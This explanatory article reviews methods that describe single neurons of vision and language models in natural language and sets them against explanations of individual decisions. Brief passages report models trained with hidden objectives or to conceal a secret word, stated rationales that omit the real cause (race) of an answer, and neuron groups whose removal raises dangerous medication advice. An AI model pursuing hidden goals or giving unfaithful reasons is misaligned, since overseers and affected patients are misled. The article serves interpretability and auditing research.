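# Describing single neurons in compositional natural language, as distinct from explaining single decisions

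## What is a description of a neuron, and how does it differ from an explanation of a decision?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a category or the next word. It does this through layers of simple arithmetic units called neurons. Training adjusts the weights that connect them, often billions of numbers. No programmer chooses these weights, and a person can learn almost nothing from reading them about what the network has learned to detect. Interpretability is the research field that tries to make this knowledge readable. It has produced heat maps, synthetic images and circuit diagrams, as well as sentences that can describe very different things about a network.

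Many explanations of neural networks account for a single output, such as why a classifier put a particular photograph in a particular class. A neuron description is about a part of the network. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) gives the example of a neuron in a scene-classification network that responds to patches of grass near animals. Its value stays low on grass with no animals around. The paper's method, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), writes such descriptions automatically. The description of the grass neuron is a general claim, not one about a particular photograph or output, so the neuron's responses to new photographs can be evidence against it.

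### The neuron as a function of the input

To describe a neuron, we can treat it as a function f_i that maps an input x to one number, f_i(x), the neuron's activation on that input. The definition of an input depends on the kind of network. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so one neuron, or channel, produces a grid of numbers for each image. Hernandez and colleagues therefore define the input as an image patch the size of the neuron's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect a single number in that grid. The grass neuron's receptive field must extend past the grass, because otherwise a nearby animal could not affect the neuron's activation.

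In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, neurons sit in the feed-forward (MLP) part of each layer. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one column of the MLP's first weight matrix together with the nonlinear function that follows it. The neuron has a value, called its activation, at every token (a word or piece of a word). In models that generate text from left to right, this activation depends only on that token and the ones before it (*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The neuron's input is therefore a token with its preceding text, and a description such as "legal clauses" is a claim about tokens in context.

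Other scalar functions of the input can also have descriptions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) take a direction v in a layer's activation space and define its activation as the inner product of v with the layer's activations. The word "unit" covers both neurons and directions. Directions matter because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated concepts. Much recent work instead describes directions learned by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features.

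A description usually concerns the inputs on which a unit "fires", and that requires a threshold. Hernandez and colleagues define the exemplar representation of neuron i as

E_i = {x ∈ X : f_i(x) > η_i},

the set of all inputs whose activation exceeds a threshold η_i. They set η_i at the 0.99 quantile of the neuron's activations, so roughly the top one per cent count as firing. Feldhus and Kopf follow another convention, under which a transformer neuron has fired whenever its activation is positive. The choice can change the description. Imagine a neuron with small positive values on all grass and large ones only on grass near animals: it is a grass neuron under the second convention and a grass-near-animals neuron under the first.

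The set E_i is defined over all possible patches, which are too many to list. Researchers approximate it by running the network on a collection of inputs, called a probing dataset, and recording the neuron's activations. MILAN then keeps the 15 images with the highest activations, each with a mask that marks where the neuron fired. These masked images serve as the exemplar set, and the describer, the model that writes the description, receives no other information about the neuron.

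Fifteen images show only a small sample of the neuron's behaviour. With a probing dataset of 10,000 images and a layer with a 7-by-7 grid of positions, the neuron has 490,000 recorded activations, of which about 4,900 exceed the 0.99 quantile. Fifteen images contain 735 positions, so the describer sees at most 15 per cent of the activations above that quantile.

The sample also contains only cases where the neuron fires. Fifteen photographs of grass beside cows and sheep fit "grass near animals", but they also fit "grass" and "farmland", and choosing between these descriptions requires knowing how the neuron behaves on images outside the set. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, repeat a warning from earlier work on language-model neurons: a label can capture something that is only correlated with what the unit does, and then fail when the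 data change. Hernandez and colleagues call their descriptions "partial" and potentially "noisy".

### What each text is a function of

Suppose the scene classifier that contains the grass neuron receives a photograph of cows in a fenced field and returns "pasture". Three different texts might accompany this output, and we can distinguish them by what each depends on.

| Text | Depends on | Example | Evidence against it |
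|---|---|---|---|
| Decision explanation | model, input, output | "The answer was 'pasture' because cows are standing on open grass." | The answer stays the same after someone edits the cows out of this photograph |
| Account of an internal state | model, input | "At this layer the network represents grass, large animals and a fence." | Editing out the fence leaves this layer's activations unchanged |
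| Neuron description | model, neuron | "This neuron fires on patches of grass near animals." | New photographs in which it fires on something else, or fails to fire on grass near animals |

A network's activations can be arranged in a table with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. An account of an internal state describes all or part of one row. An explanation of a decision uses a row and the output to identify what in the input mattered. A description of a neuron summarises a column, and because each new input adds a cell to that column, it is the only one of the three that makes a claim about inputs not yet seen.

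An explanation of a decision is usually a claim only about one photograph, and perhaps about edited versions of it, though it often sounds more general. "Because cows are standing on open grass" seems to imply something about other photographs of cows on grass, but the network might label the next such photograph "farm" without making the first explanation false.

Li and colleagues give the distinction a mathematical form. They write a model M as a pipeline x → h → y, from input through hidden state to output. To find out whether some part x̃ of an input mattered, they compute

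T_input(M, x, x̃) = d(M(x), M(x∖x̃)),

the difference d between the output on x and the output on x with x̃ removed. To describe a direction v at layer ℓ, they look for the text E that solves

T_feat(M, v, ℓ) = argmax_E 𝔼_x [ corr_t( a_v(x, ℓ, t), â(x, t, E) ) ],

where a_v is the real activation at token t and â is the activation that a second model predicts there when it receives the input x and the description E. In T_input the input x is one of the arguments, so the result belongs to that input. In T_feat the input appears only inside an average over many texts. What remains on the left is the model and the direction.

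### Explanations of single decisions

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) presents a system that assigns a bird photograph to a species and then gives a reason in a sentence. Its main example is the western grebe, a water bird. An ordinary captioning program might describe a large bird with a white neck and a black back, which would also fit a Laysan albatross. The explanation system mentions the long white neck, the pointed yellow beak and the red eye, and the red eye distinguishes the grebe from the albatross.

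The sentence depends on both the photograph and the predicted species, and Hendricks and colleagues compared it with sentences from models given only one of the two. The model given only the species produced the same sentence for every grebe, which they call a definition. The model given only the photograph produced a caption, which they call a description. Neither the definition nor the description describes anything inside the classifier.

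The training objective has one term that rewards words people had used about the same image and another that rewards sentences from which a separate text classifier can recover the species. The data were 11,788 images of 200 species, each image with five sentences by people who were describing birds with no classifier in mind. The system can therefore learn to mention a red eye because grebes have red eyes, even if the classifier's output did not depend on the eye. *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision* (2017) calls these texts post-hoc rationalisations for this reason.

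Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "justification", which shows that the evidence fits the output, from "introspection", which explains how the model arrived at it. They chose justification because it suits readers with no knowledge of computer vision. Their example of introspection is a sentence that attributes a grebe classification to the high activation of "filter 2". That sentence names a neuron, but it still explains a single decision, and readers can learn little from it without a description of what filter 2 responds to.

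An example from text ties the explanation more closely to the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues take a question about the first US president and run a language model on it with and without the words "Hint: B". Choosing among lettered answers is a small classification task, and comparing the two runs shows whether the hint affected this choice. They then train a second model to predict in words whether the answer changes, and to what. This explanation can be checked against the two runs, while free-text reasons often lack such a test. Feldhus and Kopf note that the reasons language models write for predictions tend to be plausible but are not guaranteed to be faithful to the underlying computation. However, even a correct explanation for the presidential question doesn't show how the model treats hints in other questions.

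### Accounts of one internal state

A text can also describe what a network's activations contain at one moment, without referring to any output. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) studies pairs of artificial agents that learn to cooperate by exchanging vectors of numbers. In one game, two cars must cross an intersection without seeing each other. They avoid collisions by sending messages, but the raw numbers do not show whether the messages encode exact coordinates at every step or only signal when a car enters and leaves the intersection.

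No one speaks both "neuralese" and English, so there were no parallel texts to learn from. Andreas and colleagues instead matched a vector with the human phrase that would support the same inferences about the sender. If x_a is the sender's situation and x_b the receiver's, a message z induces a distribution over possible senders' situations, β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b). The cost of translating z as z′ is

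q(z, z′) = 𝔼[ D_KL( β(z, X_b) ‖ β(z′, X_b) ) ],

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions coincide and grows as they separate. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest cost.

Andreas and colleagues wanted people to form true beliefs about what the system represents, so they rejected the idea of judging a translation by the actions it produces. A translation can produce the right action by giving the listener a false belief. In their example, one language has a name for every shape, while another has only words for "few sides" and "many sides", and the listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size. Translating "hexagon" as "few" leads the listener to pull the right lever, although a hexagon belongs with the many-sided shapes.

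Their dictionary is slightly more general than a report on one moment, because each entry covers every context in which the agent would send that vector. But each entry still translates one value of the whole message. A neuron description would instead give the meaning of a single component, such as the vector's seventh, across all messages.

Recent systems do something similar for language models without the dictionary. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt and answer questions about them. The method rescales each activation vector to match the length of the oracle's own state at a placeholder token, then adds it to that state. One test used 20 models trained to help a user guess a secret word without ever stating it. Given activations from prompts that did not contain the word, the oracle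 named it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. *PRISM* (2026) narrows the task to instructions. Its interpreter receives activations from a model's reply, but not the prompt, and lists the instructions represented in those activations.

These systems need training examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does without most of them. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, a second turns the text back into an activation, and training reduces the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. At the line break in the middle of a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the text pointed to "rabbit" as the planned rhyme. The researchers rewrote the text to be about a mouse and added the resulting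 change in activation to the model's state. The rhyme changed to match about half the time, which is decent evidence that the text captured something real about the model's state at that point.

The same text also contained inventions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the text attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt, which does not contain it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that such confabulation increased on three open models as reconstruction improved. Such errors are to be expected, Šekrst and Geld argue, because a text can let the second copy identify an activation without describing it truly. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) respond by first reconstructing the source text from the activation and then having a separate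 model answer questions about the reconstruction, which a person can inspect. A reader can check a claim about the prompt against the prompt, but checking a claim about what the model was planning or suspecting at that moment requires a further experiment, such as the one with the mouse.

The same software can explain a model's state on one input or describe a unit across all inputs, depending on the question it is used to answer. Activation oracles can take a sparse-autoencoder direction in place of an activation from a prompt. Li and colleagues do the reverse. They treat the full activation from one input as a direction and ask which other inputs align with it. The answer is a claim about all inputs, even though the vector came from only one.

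### MILAN's claim of novelty

The field's vocabulary does not follow these distinctions. Li and colleagues use "explanation" for all the texts their models produce, whether about a direction or about one prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use it for the text from a single activation. Feldhus and Kopf prefer "description" for neurons, but they also refer to "labeling" neurons and to a natural-language "explanation" of a component's function. Hernandez and colleagues say they label neurons with descriptions. Whatever a text is called, a reader has to check whether it depends on a particular input.

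To the best of Hernandez and colleagues' knowledge, MILAN was the first interpretability method to write "compositional natural language descriptions" of single features, by which they mean neurons. Earlier texts of this kind were about representations or about decisions on a particular input x. They claim as new the combination of open-ended language with a single neuron as its subject. Earlier programs had labelled neurons automatically, and some had combined concepts into logical formulas, but they used fixed lists of concepts. Hendricks and colleagues had generated free sentences, but about decisions. For work on representations, Hernandez and colleagues cite Andreas and Klein's *Analogs of Linguistic Structure in Deep Representations* (2017), which matched a network's message vectors with human expressions.

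Andreas and Klein characterise compositionality in language by operations, such as negation and coordination, that change what an utterance means in a predictable way. Inside a network, they found a single matrix that acted on its messages much like "not". The transformed messages agreed with logical negation on 97 per cent of individual objects, but on only 45 per cent of complete messages. In a neuron description, the text itself is compositional. The meaning of "grass near animals" comes from its parts and how they combine, and each part adds something that can be right or wrong. Without "near animals", the description would also cover empty lawns, where the neuron does not fire. A logical form such as (water OR river) AND NOT blue is compositional in the same sense, but ordinary language can also express relations like "near", which AND, OR and NOT cannot express on their own.

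Hernandez and colleagues also call MILAN "portable", and add that it is task-agnostic only "to a limited extent". "Portable" applies to the describer. They trained it on human annotations of about 20,000 units from seven vision models, and for a new network it needs only that network's exemplar sets, with no new human annotations. A finished description does not necessarily carry over, because neuron 239 in one network has no fixed counterpart in another. MILAN would write a new description for each.

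## Why describe neurons if single decisions can already be explained?

Describing every neuron in a network takes a lot of work. MILAN's training data include 3,904 annotated units from a single image classifier. Someone who only wants to know why a classifier returned "pasture" for one photograph can edit the photograph and see how the output changes, without describing any neuron. Describing neurons is still useful because even a large collection of explained decisions doesn't tell us what each neuron responds to. Neuron descriptions alone don't explain individual decisions either.

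### Two neurons and two classes

Suppose the last hidden layer of a scene classifier has only two neurons, with activations a₁ and a₂, and the network chooses between "pasture" and "farmyard". It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the higher score:

pasture = 2a₁ + a₂

farmyard = a₁ + 3a₂

On a photograph of cows on grass behind a fence, a₁ is 4 and a₂ is 1. The scores are 9 for "pasture" and 7 for "farmyard", so the output is "pasture". If someone blacks out the grass and the cows, a₁ falls to 0, the scores become 1 and 3, and the output changes to "farmyard". The grass and the cows are therefore a correct explanation of this decision.

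This explanation does not show what neuron 1 does on other photographs. It might fire on all grass, or only on grass near animals. These two possibilities lead to different outputs on a photograph of an empty lawn behind a fence. Removing only the cows from the first photograph would help distinguish them, but it would not show how the neuron responds to sheep or a tractor on a lawn.

Now suppose we know that neuron 1 fires on grass near animals and neuron 2 fires on fences. We still cannot tell from this what the network will answer. If we swapped the two classes' weights, both descriptions would stay true and every activation would stay the same, but the network would label the first photograph "farmyard".

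| Photograph | What neuron 1 fires on | Weights | a₁, a₂ | Pasture score | Farmyard score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass, fence | either possibility | original | 4, 1 | 9 | 7 | pasture |
| Empty lawn, fence | all grass | original | 4, 1 | 9 | 7 | pasture |
| Empty lawn, fence | grass near animals | original | 0, 1 | 1 | 3 | farmyard |
| Cows on grass, fence | grass near animals | exchanged | 4, 1 | 7 | 9 | farmyard |

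With the original weights, the pasture score minus the farmyard score is a₁ − 2a₂, so the network returns "pasture" whenever a₁ is more than twice a₂. Together, the descriptions and the weights give something close to a general rule for the network's decisions, but not an exact one, because a description usually covers whether a neuron fires and not how strongly. If a₁ is 1.5 and a₂ is 1, both neurons fire, yet the pasture score is 4 and the farmyard score is 4.5, so the output is "farmyard".

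A neuron's weights can also prevent it from affecting any decision, in which case explaining decisions cannot reveal what it detects. If neuron 1 had a weight of 2 for both classes, it would add the same amount to both scores and never affect the output.

### Using descriptions to predict errors

Real classifiers often end with a step like the one in this example. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) searched for logical forms that matched the firing of neurons in the last hidden layer of two networks. One network classified scenes. The other read a premise and a hypothesis and decided whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Mu and Andreas contrast their method with Anchors, an earlier procedure that finds conditions under which a model's prediction holds for inputs close to a given one.

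Every neuron in the last hidden layer has a weight for each class, so a neuron's description can be used to predict how the network will respond to an untested input. Mu and Andreas used such predictions to build "copy-paste" adversarial examples, which are crude edits that make the network fail. The table gives three from the sentence network. After each edit, the correct answer is "neutral", but the network answers "contradiction".

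| Neuron | Main words it responds to in the hypothesis | IoU | Weights for entailment, neutral, contradiction | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | "nobody" | 0.465 | −0.117, −0.053, 0.047 | "The ladies are cooking" becomes "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" |
| 133 | "couch" and other indoor words | 0.202 | −0.125, −0.024, 0.088 | "near a couch" added to "5 women sit around a table" |
| 15 | "sitting", "eating", "sleeping" | 0.239 | −0.083, −0.059, 0.086 | premise shortened so that it no longer rules out sitting |

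IoU (intersection over union) measures how well a description fits a neuron. It is the number of inputs where the description holds and the neuron fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Even an IoU of 0.202 was enough to build a working example, because neuron 39's weights raise the score for contradiction relative to entailment by 0.164 per unit of activation. Some neurons in this layer reached activations of about 30, which at that rate would raise the relative score by almost five.

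In the scene network, a neuron that fires on water that isn't blue contributes to the class "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", as it did in several other networks trained on the same photographs. They suspect that a bias in the training data is the cause. Another neuron contributes to "clean room" but also fires on ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room", though not in all the networks. If the pasted object was too small, the prediction usually stayed the same. Mu and Andreas give no overall success rate, so their examples show that descriptions can predict errors, but not how often they do.

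Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, automated the idea and measured how often it worked. They described each neuron in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by the words that best fit its contribution to the model's output, so these descriptions already include the neuron's effect. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they took the 100 neurons most relevant to the distinction and collected the words that would push a picture towards the wrong class. A language model turned these words into scene descriptions, and an image generator drew the scenes.

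Of every 100 pictures of dogs, CLIP mistook an average of 22.7 for deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. The other four pairs gave between 5.3 and 8.0 errors, compared with at most 1.3 for random neurons. Another comparison used no neurons and took the words closest to the wrong class in CLIP's representation. For birds mistaken for frogs, these words produced 5.0 errors, compared with 8.0 for the neuron descriptions, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. For ships mistaken for trucks, they produced none, compared with 5.7 for the neuron descriptions. The neuron descriptions therefore contributed something that the class names alone did not, although CLIP still didn't mistake most of the pictures for the wrong class.

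### Analysis, auditing and editing with MILAN

Reading the weights reveals a neuron's effect on the output only in the last layer, because an earlier neuron affects the output through many later ones. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* therefore relied mainly on ablation, setting a neuron's activation to zero and measuring what changes. In one experiment, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to describe the neurons of ResNet18, an image classifier. They ranked the neurons by properties of their descriptions, such as length or number of adjectives, and ablated the neurons in that order, 2 per cent at a time.

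Accuracy fell much faster when removal started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions than when it was random or ordered by the number of nouns. Removing neurons whose descriptions combined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes, reduced accuracy less than random removal.

Removing an early neuron can disturb every layer after it, whatever the neuron detects. Neurons with many adjectives in their descriptions are most common in the early layers, and those that combine dissimilar things are most common in the late ones. The effects of removing them may therefore reflect their layer, rather than show that the network depends most on attributes, such as colour, and on spatial relations. The random removals did not take this into account, so a fairer comparison would remove equal numbers of neurons from each layer.

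The privacy audit examined 12 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after blurring the faces in it. Hernandez and colleagues searched MILAN's descriptions of these models for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes", and inspected the matching neurons by hand. They found 142 neurons selective for human faces, a third fewer than the 213 in the same 12 kinds of model trained on unblurred photographs. Some of the 142 responded preferentially to women's faces or to Asian faces.

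Explaining single decisions would have been a poor way to find this out, because a classifier can detect faces even if none of its outputs are about faces. But the counts depend on MILAN mentioning a face whenever a neuron responds to one, and they don't show that any of these neurons affected a classification.

For the editing experiment, Hernandez and colleagues trained a new ResNet18 on ten classes, with 1,000 images each. Half of the images had the correct class name written in the top-left corner. The test images had a random class name there, and the network classified 58.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with 69.9 per cent for images without the misleading text. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined.

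Hernandez and colleagues removed each text neuron individually to measure how much accuracy fell on ordinary validation images, then deleted the least useful ones first. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points, a little under half of the gap. Applying the same ordering to all neurons, regardless of their descriptions, raised it by less than one point, so the descriptions did help. However, they chose the number 13 using results on the misleading images, which an engineer would not normally have. Using only the validation images, they would have deleted 8 neurons and gained 3.1 points.

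### The case against describing neurons

Neuron descriptions don't help a person affected by a particular decision. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to advise on pain relief, and the model recommends against medication for one patient. The patient wants to know why, whether race had anything to do with it and what would have changed the answer. A doctor can check an explanation of that decision against the patient's notes and dispute it. A catalogue of thousands of neurons does not explain the recommendation to either of them, most people would need an engineer's help to use it, and even a perfect one might not change what anyone does.

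Engineers may not need descriptions either. *NeuronTune* (2025) compares neurons' activations on inputs that a model classified correctly with their activations on inputs it got wrong. It uses this comparison to identify neurons that reflect a misleading correlation, then suppresses them while tuning the model, without anyone having to describe what they detect.

A neuron can also be accurately described and still be the wrong place to repair a model. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examined an image-reconstruction model on inputs corrupted by speckle, a grainy noise. It found 36 neurons that responded selectively to the noise, but restoring their activations did not improve the reconstruction.

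Hernandez and colleagues accept the standard behind this objection. Following Vaughan and Wallach (2020), they hold that an interpretability tool must ultimately produce "actionable insights" for people. They treat the agreement between MILAN's descriptions and human ones as a check on their method, not as proof that it is useful. An accurate catalogue of neuron descriptions fails this standard if it leads to no action, and so does an accurate explanation of a decision.

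### Evidence from recent audits

*Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) gives an example where explanations of decisions failed and a description of a feature helped. Ahsan and Wallace searched the features that sparse autoencoders had learned from two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They looked for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital note concerned a Black or a white patient, although only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature had a description about African-American ethnicity. In hospital notes, it also fired on mentions of cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds.

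They then asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening this feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening features for white patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points. The models also gave reasons for their answers, but none mentioned race, so a doctor who relied on them would have missed the cause.

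The size of the effect calls for some caution, because Ahsan and Wallace chose how strongly to change the feature partly by how many "yes" answers resulted. They also increased the feature artificially, and its influence on ordinary notes may be smaller.

The feature was much less useful for correcting bias. When asked to invent a patient who abuses cocaine, the smaller model made the patient Black 88 per cent of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64 per cent, and ablating the feature reduced it to 46 per cent. But in more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from a hospital note, ablating seven or nine race-related features at once changed the models' preference between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9 per cent. An instruction to make no assumptions based on race reduced the bias in four of the five tasks, though it overcorrected in the one about cocaine.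 Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes the models may mix information about race with clinical concepts, so that no small set of features contains it.

Existing descriptions were also unreliable on hospital notes. A public database described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in these notes the feature fired on heart-valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace had to write new descriptions from clinical text before they could use the features.

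In *LINE* (2026), neuron descriptions helped flag ImageNet classes where a classifier relies on misleading features. The comparison covered six classes, three that an earlier dataset had marked as heavily affected and three that it had not, so it is more a demonstration than a search for unknown problems.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, tested an auditing method on two language models that they had trained to have hidden objectives, including promoting an invented dessert brand. They looked for features that could not be reconstructed from those of four other models. In all six runs used for this test, the highest-ranked feature corresponded to the hidden objective, and intervening on the model's activations reduced the unwanted behaviour to zero.

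This is strong evidence for auditing individual features but weaker evidence for describing them, because the features that exposed the hidden objectives were new and had no descriptions yet. The method found them by comparing activations. Descriptions become useful at the next step, when an auditor has to decide whether a suspicious feature is harmless. Wu and Che treat automatically written descriptions as hypotheses and check them with new examples, altered prompts and interventions.

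### Starting from a decision and describing the neurons behind it

Describing neurons and explaining decisions can support each other, since explaining a decision can show which of a network's many neurons are worth describing. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), researchers took one image from each of seven classes known to suffer from misleading correlations. They traced the features behind each prediction and found the misleading one, such as graffiti. They report that ablating such features made the model less biased. Explaining a single decision located the feature, and the repair applied to other images too.

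Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do this automatically for language models. For a given prompt, their system estimates how much each neuron contributed to the most likely next words:

α = a × ∂(target)/∂a,

where a is the neuron's activation and the target is the sum of the scores of the top five words. The derivative measures how much the target would change if a changed slightly. In the two-neuron example the derivative of the pasture score with respect to a₁ is simply the weight 2, so neuron 1 contributes 4 × 2 = 8 of the 9 points. ADAG applies the same idea to neurons in any layer and discards those with small contributions.

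It then groups neurons that respond to the same words in the prompt and have similar effects on the output. A language model writes two descriptions for each group, one of the words that activate it and one of the outputs it makes more or less likely. Ordinary neuron descriptions don't include these effects on the output.

Arora and colleagues tested the system on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 per cent. Ablating two labelled groups changed the output in ways that fit their labels. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 per cent and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 per cent. Without the "capital city first token" group, the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4 per cent.

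They also compared automatic descriptions with a human expert's for eight groups of neurons, scoring each description by how well a language model could use it to predict the group's measurements. For the words that activate a group, the average scores were almost equal, at 0.774 for the automatic descriptions and 0.779 for the expert's. For the effects on the output, the automatic descriptions scored 0.812 and the expert's 0.648. However, each automatic description was the best of 20 attempts by the same scoring method, which gave the system an advantage.

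A harder test used a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about medication. Llama did so in 28 per cent of replies without any intervention. The table shows what happened when Arora and colleagues removed or doubled a group's activity.

| Label of the group | Harmful replies with the group removed | Harmful replies with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
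| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Removing the group of neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" made harmful advice far more common, as the label suggests, though it also raised the share of incoherent replies from 5 to 21 per cent. But removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful replies, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what their labels suggest. Someone using only the labels to choose which neurons to remove would have made the model more dangerous by removing the "unsafe" group, and missed a useful change by keeping the "deflection" group.

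The descriptions also cover less than an ordinary neuron description. Arora and colleagues derived them from about 150 variants of one prompt, so each description summarises what a group of neurons does across those variants. The same neurons may respond to something quite different in a conversation about another subject.

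## How is a description composed from a fixed list of concepts?

The simplest automatic way to describe a neuron is to compare its firing with each concept in a list and choose the closest match. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for image classifiers in *Network Dissection*. Their probing dataset, Broden, combines several collections of images with labels that show where each concept appears. The labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 kinds of scene, 234 kinds of part, and smaller numbers of materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image.

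To label neuron k, the method runs the network on every image and finds the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. It enlarges the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the image and marks every pixel above the threshold, which gives a mask M_k(x) for each image x. It then compares this mask with L_c(x), the pixels that have the label for concept c:

IoU(k, c) = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

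This is the IoU from the last section, counted in pixels. The sums include images on which the neuron hardly responds, so a concept's score drops whenever the concept appears and the neuron doesn't fire.

The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label, and Bau and colleagues call the neuron a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This cutoff is low, but the threshold on activations makes high scores difficult. A neuron fires on about 0.5 per cent of pixels, so a concept that covers 5 per cent of them can't score much above 0.10, even if it includes every pixel where the neuron fires. Their project page shows neurons with labels such as "house", "dog" and "train", with scores from 0.087 to 0.293.

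They also asked people whether each label described most of the 15 image regions that activated a neuron most strongly. They included only neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human-written descriptions. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent, because Broden has too few simple colours and textures to describe most neurons there. One neuron that a person had described as "horizontal lines" received the label "crosswalk".

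Bau and colleagues also tested whether single neurons are a sensible thing to label. They replaced the 256 neurons of one layer with random mixtures of the same neurons. The mixtures preserve all the information in the layer, and the rest of the network can be adjusted to give exactly the same outputs. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 per cent. In this network, at least, individual neurons corresponded to human concepts much more often than random mixtures did.

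### Combining concepts into a formula

A single label can be too broad or too narrow for a neuron. Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5 per cent threshold and the IoU score, but allowed descriptions to combine concepts. They used a list of 1,105 concepts to describe the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to classify scenes. Every concept on the list is a logical form. If L₁ and L₂ are logical forms, so are L₁ AND L₂, L₁ OR L₂ and NOT L₁. Each form is true or false at every pixel, so its IoU is calculated the same way as a single concept's.

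Suppose a neuron fires on 50 regions in a set of images. The label "water" covers 100 regions, and the neuron fires on 40 of them. Of the 100 water regions, 45 are blue, and the neuron fires on only 2 of those.

| Description | Regions covered | Covered regions where the neuron fires | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 100 | 40 | 40 / 110 = 0.36 |
| water AND blue | 45 | 2 | 2 / 93 = 0.02 |
| water AND NOT blue | 55 | 38 | 38 / 67 = 0.57 |

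Excluding blue water from the description removes 43 regions where the neuron does not fire and only 2 where it does, so the score rises.

Scoring every formula would take too long. Chaining just three of the 1,105 concepts with the connectives AND, OR and AND NOT gives about 12 billion formulas. Mu and Andreas used a beam search, which keeps only a few candidates at each step. It scores all the single concepts, keeps the ten best, extends each of these with every other concept, and keeps the ten best of the roughly 33,000 results. It repeats the extending and selecting until the formulas reach a maximum length, which was ten concepts for most of their analysis.

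Adding a concept with OR can raise the IoU even if the concept is only weakly related to the neuron's firing. Let I be the number of pixels in the intersection and U the number in the union. If the concept adds h new pixels where the neuron fires and m where it doesn't, the IoU changes from I/U to (I + h)/(U + m), which is an improvement whenever h/m is greater than I/U. For a neuron whose best label scores 0.059, it is enough to add 6 pixels where the neuron fires for every 100 where it doesn't. An unrelated concept would add only about 0.5 for every 100, so some connection to the firing is still needed.

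### What the formulas found

The average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase is unavoidable, since the longer formulas include the shorter ones and can also fit chance patterns in the probing dataset. But the formulas sometimes corrected a label. Neuron 106 was labeled "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts scored 0.12, and one of ten scored 0.17. The ten-concept formula joins bullrings, pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, and excludes football fields and railings. The neuron responds to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was only the best single match.

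Formulas also separated neurons that had shared a label. Fifteen neurons had the label "pool table" and twelve had "house". Of the single-concept labels, 42 per cent belonged to just one neuron, compared with 97 per cent of the three-concept formulas. This shows that the neurons fire differently, though two formulas can also differ only in a minor detail.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons alongside their formulas and judged that 88 (69 per cent) had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that the other 40 (31 per cent) were polysemantic. The formulas of the meaningful neurons served two purposes.

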